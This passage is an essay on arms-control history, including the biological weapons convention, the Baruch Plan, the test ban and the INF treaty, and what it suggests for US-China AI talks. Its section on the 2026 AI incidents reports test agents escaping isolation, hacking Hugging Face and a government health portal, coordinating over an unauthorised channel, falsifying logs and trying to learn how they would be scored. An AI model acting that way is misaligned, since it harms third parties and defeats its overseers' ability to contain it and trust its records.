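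Space weapons became harder to distinguish from peaceful technology. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections, because American officials were confident they could recognise one. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and the Americans struggled to prove it was harmless. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might reveal too much about American military and civilian activities in space. The same two governments signed the INF Treaty in 1987, so mutual hostility does not fully explain the failure.

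Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies, splitting some by period to make 29 cases, and judged that 23 strongly support the theory. They scored the cases themselves, sometimes generously. For example, they count motor vehicles as strong support, although their table records no attempt to limit that technology. Five of the other cases are neutral, and one, biology since 1953, has only "moderate" support.

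### Nuclear, chemical and biological technology

Nuclear technology has few uses, but its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets. They raised no wider danger to their defences, and they saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore lets members without nuclear weapons produce the ingredients of a bomb, provided that inspectors can check how those ingredients are used.

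Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart in both chemistry and biology. Few military units handle the weapons, but the related civilian industries are everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe give chemistry and post-1953 biology identical scores, yet they place chemistry in the category where inspection can work and biology in the "dead zone." The scores alone cannot explain why the chemical weapons ban has inspectors and the biological weapons ban does not.

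The missing factor is probably the number of places inspectors would have to check. Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation in later talks on biological inspections, contrasted chemical and biological facilities in a speech to the other delegates, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said that a limited number of plants make the precursors of chemical weapons, and that these substances are so toxic and corrosive that the plants need recognisable equipment. Inspectors can list such plants and visit them all. But almost any biological facility of reasonable size could do some weapons work. James Lewis recalls in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis that early efforts to control biological weapons even considered restricting breweries.

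Mahley was defending a decision to reject inspections, so it suited him to stress the contrast. Timing mattered too, since Moscow came to accept on-site inspection only after it had signed the biological ban. (Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well.)

### Nixon's renunciation and the convention of 1972

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, the first international limit on biological weapons, banned their use in war but not their possession. The United States built an offensive programme during the Second World War and kept it until Richard Nixon ended it on 25 November 1969. His order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced the use of biological weapons and confined research on them to defence, but kept chemical weapons as a deterrent. Three months later Nixon gave up toxins, the poisons that living things produce, on similar terms.

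Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". His administration also thought they had little military use, and he gave them up without asking for anything in return. This made a treaty easier to reach but weakened the case for insisting on inspection. A government that has already decided it is better off without a weapon gives up nothing more by signing a ban, even if the other side cheats.

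Inspection was unlikely because the Soviet Union would not accept it and Britain, which had proposed the ban, doubted that verification was technically possible. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, defines what it bans by purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention later did, so it allows work with dangerous organisms for peaceful and protective ends. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

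### Biopreparat

When the Soviet Union signed the convention, it was starting a massive expansion of a biological weapons programme that dated from the 1920s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that the government presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Its scientists knew the programme for weapons against people as Ferment. Another programme, Ekology, covered weapons against animals and crops. Communist Party leaders and the General Staff made the main decisions in such secrecy that Biopreparat's scientists learned of some of them by talking to military colleagues.

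Western governments had reason to suspect that the Soviet Union was violating the ban. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. But foreign governments had no right to inspect the laboratory, and satellite pictures of its roof could not show whether the work inside broke the ban.

The first detailed evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the programme he described was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The public knew nothing of him until a British newspaper published his story in 1994, according to the biological weapons expert Raymond Zilinskas. By then Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, had also defected. Russia had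 also admitted, in 1992, that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, which was the most complete violation of a postwar arms-control agreement that any superpower had confessed to.

Intelligence about dual-use plants can also produce false alarms. In August 1998, the United States deliberately bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it suspected of chemical weapons work. American officials said that a soil sample contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. Lewis cites the bombing, and the satellite images and soil samples that led to it, but wrongly says that the United States bombed the factory "inadvertently" and suspected it of making biological weapons. The episode is better evidence of how hard it is to judge a chemical plant from outside than a biological one.

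### The visits of the 1990s

Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered an end to the programme in 1992, but American officials were unsure whether he controlled it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Concerned as Russia Balks on Germ Vow* reported that they suspected military leaders of hiding parts of it from him. They also complained that Russia had not given an adequate account of Biopreparat.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States reached what became known as the trilateral agreement. Russia said it would halve the staff of its military biological projects and cut their funding by 30%. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Russia also promised access at any time to its non-military biological sites, where visitors could take samples and talk to staff. For military sites, Russia agreed only to working groups that would consider reciprocal visits, as long as the visits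 respected confidential information.

Few visits followed. In April 1994 a British minister told Parliament that British and American experts had visited five sites, all non-military, in November 1992, September 1993 and January 1994 (Hansard, 1994). A later answer in Hansard lists four sites and two rounds of visits, in October 1993 and January 1994. On either count, the visitors saw a small part of a very large programme. Ten years after the agreement, the United States still refused to certify that Russia was complying with the convention.

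The terms of the agreement help explain this poor result. Visitors had free access to civilian sites, where Russia had least to lose, but not to the military laboratories where any remaining weapons work was most likely. As in Iraq, the most suspicious sites were also the most sensitive.

### The protocol of 2001

The Soviet violation persuaded many governments that the convention needed inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol, or additional agreement, to provide them. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise draft of 218 pages. Under the draft, members would declare certain facilities, inspectors would visit some of them, and a member could ask for an investigation if it suspected a violation. The Acronym Institute, which followed the talks, reported that some fifty countries, nearly all the participants, wanted to finish the negotiations.

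On 25 July 2001 Mahley announced that the United States would not accept the draft and that no amendment could make it acceptable. His main objection was that inspections would not work. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and said they changed too often for any list to stay accurate. The protocol would cover an almost random set of these facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that set. Most visits would be in countries unlikely to cheat. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce reliable information.

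Mahley then argued that inspections would do harm. The United States had the largest declared biological defence programme and so had the most secrets to lose. Drug companies could also suffer, because an observant visitor might work out a firm's market size from its production capacity. If a company hid such details, rivals could call this suspicious. Mahley also objected that the Senate would not approve the protocol, and that some governments wanted to use it to abolish export controls on biological technology.

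These objections closely match the description of the dead zone. Mahley told the other governments that the draft "would put national security and confidential business information at risk".

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". Supporters of the draft wanted a government considering cheating to be less sure it could keep the secret, though they did not expect inspectors to find every hidden laboratory. James Leonard, a former American arms negotiator, conceded to a congressional committee that the protocol was imperfect but thought it would still make the United States safer.

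Who was right depends on the kind of cheating the protocol was supposed to prevent. Mahley wanted it to deter even small groups, and his argument is convincing for a few people working in an ordinary laboratory. It is weaker for a program like Biopreparat, which needed large plants and employed between 1,000 and 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens. His point about random samples applies to routine visits but not to investigations of a particular suspicion. When Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States knew which institutes to worry about but had no treaty right to enter them. Inspection would have been most useful then, because inspectors could have followed up on what he told them.

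In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported on American biodefence research that came close to the limits of the convention. Diplomats told Rissanen, for *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (2002), that the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations to other members. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the United States was reluctant to open such projects to outsiders, and this was another reason it rejected the protocol. Defensive research can involve making small amounts of the agents it is meant to defend against, so other governments had good reason to ask about it.

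The protocol might have failed even without the American decision to reject it. Some delegations still insisted on abolishing any parallel export controls, which the United States and its allies would not accept. But the United States went on to block the alternatives too. Less than two hours before a conference closed that December, it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the meeting broke up without agreement. By the following September it opposed even the annual follow-up meetings it had offered in exchange for ending the mandate.

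The United States had suggested replacing the protocol with international investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, during which the host government would control the area. Rissanen considered this inadequate because investigators could not examine suspect facilities. Dando and Whitby (2025) conclude that two decades have been wasted. They think a stronger convention will probably need declarations, visits and inspections much like those in the 2001 draft.

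### Did the ban reward cheating?

Biopreparat is the standard example of the danger of signing an agreement that nobody can check. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, has raised it in the debate over AI talks with China.

The convention failed to stop the Soviet biological weapons programme, and Moscow faced few consequences for the violation. It kept the programme largely hidden for 17 years, and after the confession the main consequences were a handful of visits and some delay to American aid. What the Soviet Union gained is much less clear. The weapons could not deter an enemy who did not know about them, and the Soviet Union never used them in a war with the West. The United States had already decided it could do without biological weapons, giving up its own before the treaty, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Without inspections, cheating carried little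 risk, and the same terms would be much more dangerous for a technology that could change the balance of power.

Without inspections, a country that had given up biological weapons also could not prove it. After 1969, American intelligence operatives spread false stories that the United States was still making them. Soviet leaders appear to have believed the stories and increased anthrax production in response, according to a history by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas described in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Inspectors in American laboratories might have corrected the mistake. The false stories may have enlarged the Soviet programme, though they did not start it, since it was decades older.

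Accusations were also hard to settle without inspectors. The Acronym Institute reported that in November 2001 the United States accused six countries of having secret biological weapons programmes. One was Iraq, whose programmes had in fact been idle for years. Rissanen points out that such charges strengthened the case for the verification system that the United States had just rejected.

### Did the ban restrain anyone else?

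Defenders of the convention can reply that it established a norm, a shared expectation that no respectable state has biological weapons. Mahley himself appealed to this norm on the day he rejected the protocol, when he told reporters that the ban still bound all 143 members, according to USINFO (2001), an American government information service. Membership has grown since then. Russia today denies having biological weapons, as NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes, and does not claim a right to them.

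But it is hard to show that the norm changed what governments did. The United States gave up its biological weapons before the convention existed, so the treaty cannot explain that decision. Between the treaty's signing and the end of the 1980s, half a dozen or more countries decided to develop such weapons. Many of the states that complied may never have wanted them, and membership figures do not distinguish these states from those the treaty restrained.

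Lewis instead attributes restraint to the weapons themselves, which he thinks are too unpredictable to be worth using, since they may infect the attacker. He writes that no one has used a biological weapon "other than in a salad bar and a ...", but he is wrong about that. Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the 1930s and 1940s, and someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001. The subway attack he seems to have in mind, in Tokyo in 1995, used sarin, a chemical weapon. The Japanese campaign shows that the practical drawbacks do not always deter an army. They may have deterred later armies, though, and nuclear weapons gave the strongest states another way to threaten an enemy.

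The norm probably has the most effect where people can expose violations. The Soviet government signed the ban and broke it for years without having to answer to journalists or an independent legislature. American officials had to explain their biodefence work after a newspaper reported it, although that work was far smaller than Biopreparat and its legality was debatable. An unverified ban meant to reassure an open society about a closed one can therefore restrain the open society more.

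## Shared danger as a condition for agreement

James Lewis, writing for CEPA, sets three conditions for an international agreement on AI. Governments must perceive the same risk, they must agree that it needs addressing, and only a few of them can be involved in the negotiations. After American researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack only bacteria, some people called for such an agreement. Lewis responded that those calls were premature.

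The first two conditions differ because a government can recognise a danger and still believe it can cope alone. Lewis thinks this is true of China, which has expressed concern about AI as a weapon yet seems to think it can manage the risk without pausing development. On the third condition, he expects each additional government to make agreement harder, so he would not begin at the United Nations. He would also deny company leaders equal standing with states, which may be awkward because companies build the technology.

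Lewis takes his first condition from the Cold War. Soviet and American leaders remembered the Second World War and feared a nuclear one, and he credits the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 with inspiring a generation of agreements. But leaders in 1946 had even fresher memories of war, and their attempt to control atomic energy failed.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy. American officials asked a group of consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to prepare a proposal. The group assumed that inspectors alone could not stop countries from making bombs. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), it instead proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. The authority would spread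 the plants among many countries, so that no country would gain much if the system collapsed.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private industry and added penalties. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no government could veto. He worried about breakout, warning that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working.

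Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Under his treaty, governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. They would consider how to verify compliance only after that, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Soviet Union would keep its Security Council veto.

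Each side had good reason to want the other to go first. The Soviet terms required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. Under the American terms, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits while the United States went on making bombs, and Washington could then withdraw. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

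The American ambassador in Moscow complained in a telegram that Gromyko's plan obscured "the basic issue, which is inspection" (Smith, 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). According to a press report from the time, Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko thought the Americans exaggerated the importance of inspection, which he said could not guarantee peace. Baruch put much of his effort into abolishing the veto. This was a poor choice because, as Wallace pointed out, if a country broke the treaty the others could respond as they liked, and even go to war, whatever happened in the Security Council.

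The Soviet position shifted on paper. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked to add permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin approved. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. The Department of Energy is therefore slightly unfair in writing that neither side showed any inclination to alter its position. At the end of December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

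Stalin probably would not have accepted any version. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

### Why fear was not enough in 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe recount that Americans in 1946 widely expected the next major war to destroy whole cities, and that this fear of the bomb helped turn a plan far more intrusive than the United Nations Charter into official policy.

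The leaders were less frightened. Many American officials expected their atomic monopoly to last for years and thought they could stay ahead afterwards. They also wanted the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet army in Europe. Stalin seems to have feared neither the bomb's effects nor an arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

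This fits Lewis's first condition, as long as the fear that counts is the decision-makers' own. It also suggests that the danger has to be mutual. In 1946 the United States could destroy Soviet cities with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had none to retaliate with. Soviet leaders preferred to respond by building their own, and an agreement would have got in the way. The number of participants mattered much less, since the deadlock was between only two of the commission's twelve members.

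Fear could also have led to an attack. While only the United States had the bomb, several American generals wanted to use force to stop the Soviet Union from getting it. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, called for Washington to threaten war. Alarm about AI may not bring rivals together, because a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive weapon may prefer sabotage to a treaty.

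Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan failed for so many reasons that better policymaking would not have saved it. Success would have required very different circumstances, such as two sides of roughly equal military strength. They are cautious about applying a single case to AI, but they find that extreme proposals can win official support when a technology is frightening enough. Much of this support is cynical or short-lived. Baruch and his team, for example, backed international control only on terms that required the United States to give up little. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that any plan carried out in stages favours one side or the other while it is under way. An AI agreement that began by counting chips and ended by limiting models would have the same problem.

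Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons in some respects. The risk of an AI accident may seem subtle or far-fetched beforehand. More nuclear weapons also add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but they see no similar plateau for AI, so neither side may ever feel that it has enough. In 2021, a year before the American chip controls, they did think that today's great powers knew more about one another than those of 1946 and that their interests were less opposed. The claim about interests now looks optimistic.

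### The testing moratorium and the Cuban crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war before Moscow agreed to remove them. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that American-Soviet nuclear negotiations had produced "zero substantive results" before the crisis. (McGuire worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department and later led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council.) Within ten months of the crisis, the two governments had agreed to set up an emergency hotline and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

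McGuire's claim is too strong. Pressure for a test ban began with fallout. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific, about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radiation, which contributed to one man's death. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the worldwide protests that followed and the growing worry about contaminated food. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and agreed on how to detect tests. They proposed 170 monitoring posts, which they thought could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons.

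The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons from November 1958 until September 1961. The pause was a substantive result, even though no treaty required it. In December 1959 the three governments and nine others signed the Antarctic Treaty, which demilitarised the continent.

It is more convincing to make the narrower claim that no binding agreement between the two superpowers limited either side's nuclear programme before the Cuban crisis. The Antarctic Treaty did not require them to give up any weapons. The testing moratorium depended on goodwill, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, ended it under pressure from his military during a confrontation over West Berlin. The two sides then tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

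The United States and the Soviet Union had come close to a test ban treaty without a shock like the Cuban missile crisis. By the spring of 1960, negotiators had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which would be suspended for a time. They left the number of inspections and the length of the suspension for their leaders to settle at a summit in Paris. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. The U-2 and Berlin crises pushed the two countries apart on a test ban, the same issue on which the Cuban crisis is supposed to have united them.

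The inspection offers are also mixed evidence of what the Cuban missile crisis changed. The table combines figures from Burr and Montford with those in Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

| Date | Inspections a year the United States wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 20 | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10, though Kennedy would consider 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |
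| July 1963 | None, once the ban left out underground tests | None |

Two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he would again accept inspections. This was roughly what Moscow had offered in 1960, and the talks stalled over the number of inspections. Even the most dangerous moment of the Cold War had not removed the trade-off between transparency and security. Khrushchev later explained in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

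The two sides reached agreement by avoiding the problem of inspections. In 1959, 1961 and 1962, the United States had proposed banning tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect the other's tests without inspectors. Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963, more than six months after the crisis, and accepted it on 2 July. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003), negotiators in Moscow then finished the treaty in ten days.

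Burr and Montford believe that the Cuban missile crisis made both governments keener on a test ban, but it was not the only cause. Kennedy made a conciliatory speech in June 1963 that Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. Both leaders also wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, though Kennedy worried most about China, which rejected the treaty, and Khrushchev about West Germany. Two governments can therefore agree even if the dangers they fear are somewhat different, provided that the same agreement addresses both sides' fears.

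The treaty sharply reduced the fallout that frightened citizens in both countries, but it did little about the arms race, and both governments kept the weapons they wanted. Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising them an extensive programme of underground tests. Kimball and Boese note that the drop in fallout weakened public pressure for a complete ban.

The treaty's history supports Lewis's preference for small negotiations, with some qualification. Three governments wrote the treaty, and 124 states now belong to it. But France and China, which had no part in the talks, kept testing above ground, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

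### The AI incidents of 2026

The nearest thing to a shared shock in AI came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. VOA, the American government broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

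An independent investigation published in August 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. They attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would be scored. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company did not find out until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, that its agents were probably responsible. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

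Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training of new models for two weeks, and in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the company over the Hugging Face breach. Australia's known response was to make its own case public. The main step by Washington and Beijing was an agreement in late September to continue talks on advanced AI and set up an incident channel, a confidence-building measure like the 1963 hotline.

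The attack may have contributed to this, given the timing, but it is hard to say how much. The two governments had already held talks on AI in 2024, and China had wanted a regular dialogue since before then.

The incidents were also much less frightening than the Cuban crisis. In 1962 each leader knew that the other could destroy his country within days. In July 2026 one company's agents attacked another company, and Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that an American laboratory had failed to control its own test. McGuire argues that Chinese leaders have never experienced anything like the Cuban crisis and worry more about falling behind the United States than about a common catastrophe. He uses this to argue for tighter export controls, but it plausibly explains why the two governments have agreed to so little, even if one rejects that policy.

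Fallout is a better comparison. It came from nuclear tests and harmed people in uninvolved countries, though no government intended the harm. An agent that escaped from a test and shut down a hospital abroad would be a similar accident, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on cases like this. They could agree on how companies should contain agents during tests, but verification would be harder than it was for the 1963 test ban. Governments could detect an atmospheric explosion from far away, whereas OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents as the likely attackers.

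Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents from deliberate attacks using AI. Both governments would like to prevent accidents, but each may want to keep the option of attacking the other. McGuire expects AI-enabled Chinese operations to become perhaps the largest security threat to the United States and its allies, a fear Beijing does not share.

Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was for the two countries to start discussing how each saw the risks of advanced AI. The 2026 incidents gave both governments a reason to talk about accidents, but so far neither has treated them as a reason to limit its own AI development in return for the other doing the same.

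## Negotiating from a position of strength

Two rivals may accept a limit because they fear the same accident. One of them can also negotiate from a position of strength, by building a weapon that the other fears enough to make concessions for its removal. Some advocates now apply this second approach to American AI chips.

The claim is that a government accepts a limit when refusing would leave it worse off than agreeing. Being stronger is not enough to make a rival agree, because the rival's choice depends on B in the earlier worked example, the value of a limit compared with having no agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Moscow would lose 2 by giving up its newest missiles. B is then −2, and Moscow refuses. If NATO threatens a deployment that would make Moscow lose 5, and promises to cancel it in return for a deal, B rises to 3. But if NATO means to deploy whatever happens,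 Moscow loses the 5 either way and B is still −2. A buildup therefore gives leverage only if the side building would stop in return for a deal. The rival can also reduce its loss from the deployment by building something in response, which lowers B.

### Ford's argument

Christopher Ford oversaw arms control at the State Department towards the end of Donald Trump's first term. In late 2024 he made his version of the claim to members of Congress and their staff in a speech, *Leveraging Strength into Peace*, published on New Paradigms Forum. He told them that arms control may be in a coma but is not dead.

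Ford places pairs of countries on a "continuum of community". Those at one end, such as the United States and Britain, trust each other enough to need no treaty, while those at the other trust each other too little to conclude one or rely on it. Arms control belongs in the middle, where governments worry about each other but still think a deal is conceivable. Ford suspects that the United States and Russia have become too hostile for any agreement. He thinks one with China remains possible in theory, but Beijing has shown no interest.

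Russia and China see no reason to negotiate, he argues, because both expect to do well without a treaty. He wants the United States to change that expectation, which does not require restoring trust. Arms control should begin, in his words, "not with agreement-seeking but instead with resolute statecraft and counterstrategy". He calls for more nuclear weapons of less than intercontinental range, including a new sea-launched cruise missile, and probably a larger arsenal overall. He also wants factories that can produce more warheads quickly, because a country with little capacity leads its rival to think it can probably win an arms race. He would make these preparations in public, since weapons that Moscow and Beijing do not know about cannot influence them.

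Cooper (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, recommending limited arms racing, enough to narrow the gaps with Russia and China and give them a reason to talk. The main alternative is to keep talking until Moscow and Beijing rediscover a common interest in stability. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official, doubts this approach in his contribution to *Aligning Arms Control with the New Security Environment* (Albertson, 2024). He expects further efforts at persuasion to achieve as little as past ones. That is a reason to look for another approach, but it does not show that a buildup would work.

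Ford's evidence that it would is the INF Treaty of 1987.

### The INF negotiation

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of western Europe but no part of the American mainland except Alaska. Allied governments already needed regular reassurance that the United States would risk its own cities to defend theirs. The Soviets deployed the missile under pressure from missile designers and factories, and it does not seem to have been a calculated move against the allies. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* cites a senior party official who recalled that the defence minister and a few party secretaries made the decision without expert advice.

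NATO ministers answered on 12 December 1979 with the dual-track decision. The United States would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in western Europe, while offering to negotiate over them and the Soviet missiles together. Moscow saw this as a threatening escalation. According to Burr (2009), in *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, the decision contributed to the collapse of détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s. Some in Moscow called it the "last drop" that left them with nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan, which the Soviet army did later that month.

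In November 1981 Ronald Reagan proposed the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its planned missile deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types of missile. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, write that West Germany and Pentagon hardliners had pressed for the idea, while some of the more dovish American officials opposed it. Savranskaya and Blanton suggest that the Americans who drafted it saw almost no chance that Moscow would accept. The Soviet Union would have had to destroy missiles already in place in return for NATO cancelling a deployment that had not begun.

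Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation from 1981 to 1983, looked for a compromise. In the summer of 1982, on the walk outside Geneva that gives *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984* its title, he sounded out his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, on a plan that would have left each side some missiles in Europe. Neither government accepted it.

The American missiles began to arrive in late 1983, despite large protests, and the Soviet delegation walked out. Until the two governments resumed talks in early 1985, the dual-track decision would have looked like a failed threat. The new talks covered intermediate-range missiles, long-range missiles and Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for missile defences partly based in space. *The Strategic Concept* attributes the Soviet return to Reagan's re-election, which meant four more years of the same American policy. Mikhail Gorbachev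 did not become leader until March 1985, so his leadership cannot explain the decision to resume talks.

The important concessions came later.

| Soviet position | When Moscow gave it up |
|---|---|
| A treaty must take account of British and French nuclear forces | Reykjavik summit, October 1986 |
| A deal on intermediate-range missiles must be part of a package that also limits SDI | February 1987 |
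| The Oka, a new missile tested to only 400 kilometres, must stay outside the treaty | April 1987 |
| Some missiles may remain in Soviet Asia | July 1987, after movement at Reykjavik |

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, more than Reagan had asked for in 1981. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gassert and colleagues put the total at only 3% or 4% of existing nuclear arsenals, and neither side had to destroy the warheads.

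### What moved Moscow

Ford credits the treaty to NATO's decision to deploy and its refusal to back down. Good Soviet evidence supports part of this. Gorbachev described the Pershing II in 1986 as "a gun pressed to our temple", and wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had removed it. NATO's experts put the missile's flight time at 15 to 20 minutes, while Soviet officials spoke of five to eight. Either figure left little time to decide whether an attack was real. In April 1987 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, also told Gorbachev that the United States would have to station missiles similar to the Oka in Europe if the Soviet Union kept the Oka, and Gorbachev gave way.

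A Brookings history of the negotiations (2016) examines why a treaty that was out of reach in 1981–83 became possible in 1985–87. The American missiles alone cannot explain the change, because their arrival first led to a walkout and more than a year without talks. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" and persuaded Moscow to harden its position.

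Savranskaya and Blanton trace the change to Soviet thinking that began well before the deployments. In 1968 and 1972, studies for the General Staff found that an army that planned to advance 150 kilometres a day could not manage 50 across a nuclear battlefield, and that most of its soldiers would die of radiation sickness. By the mid-1970s, war planners realised that nuclear weapons would cancel out the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. They could not say so openly, because Communist doctrine required every war plan to end in victory. In 1985 the General Staff drafted a proposal to abolish nuclear weapons. The drafters expected Washington to refuse, but calculated that the Soviet Union would benefit if Washington agreed.

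Gorbachev had his own reasons for adopting the plan in January 1986. He thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy, and he came to believe that Reagan truly wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. He also pushed concessions past his generals. He kept Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, out of the meeting at which he gave up the Oka, and the defence minister called the decision a "state crime". A month later a West German amateur pilot landed a light plane in central Moscow, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the minister. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), most of that year's boldest proposals on cuts and inspection came from the Soviet side.

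SDI is particularly awkward for the argument from strength, because Gorbachev made his concession as his fear of the American programme faded. He agreed to separate the missile treaty from SDI in February 1987, after Soviet scientists had persuaded him that the system would not work. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had argued that Moscow should sign quickly while Reagan was still in office, because the next president might be harder to deal with. Reagan also had reason to hurry. He badly needed a success after the Iran-Contra affair, in which his officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the money to support rebels in Nicaragua.

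Participants' own explanations call for some caution. George H. W. Bush was campaigning for re-election in 1992 when he claimed that "peace through strength" had worked. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, replies that Gorbachev, Dobrynin and Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev all denied that American military power had overawed them, but few statesmen would admit to being overawed. Gorbachev's line about the gun was also useful to him, because it justified a treaty under which his country destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

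Without the deployments, Gorbachev would have had to give up the SS-20s for nothing. But the deployments do not explain why the Soviet Union accepted terms in 1987 that it had rejected in 1983. The change of leader and the state of the economy better explain that shift. The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* argues that people who believe in bargaining through strength usually start with a successful treaty and look back for earlier weapons spending, which they are bound to find because the United States was nearly always spending on nuclear weapons.

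### Missile defence as a bargaining chip

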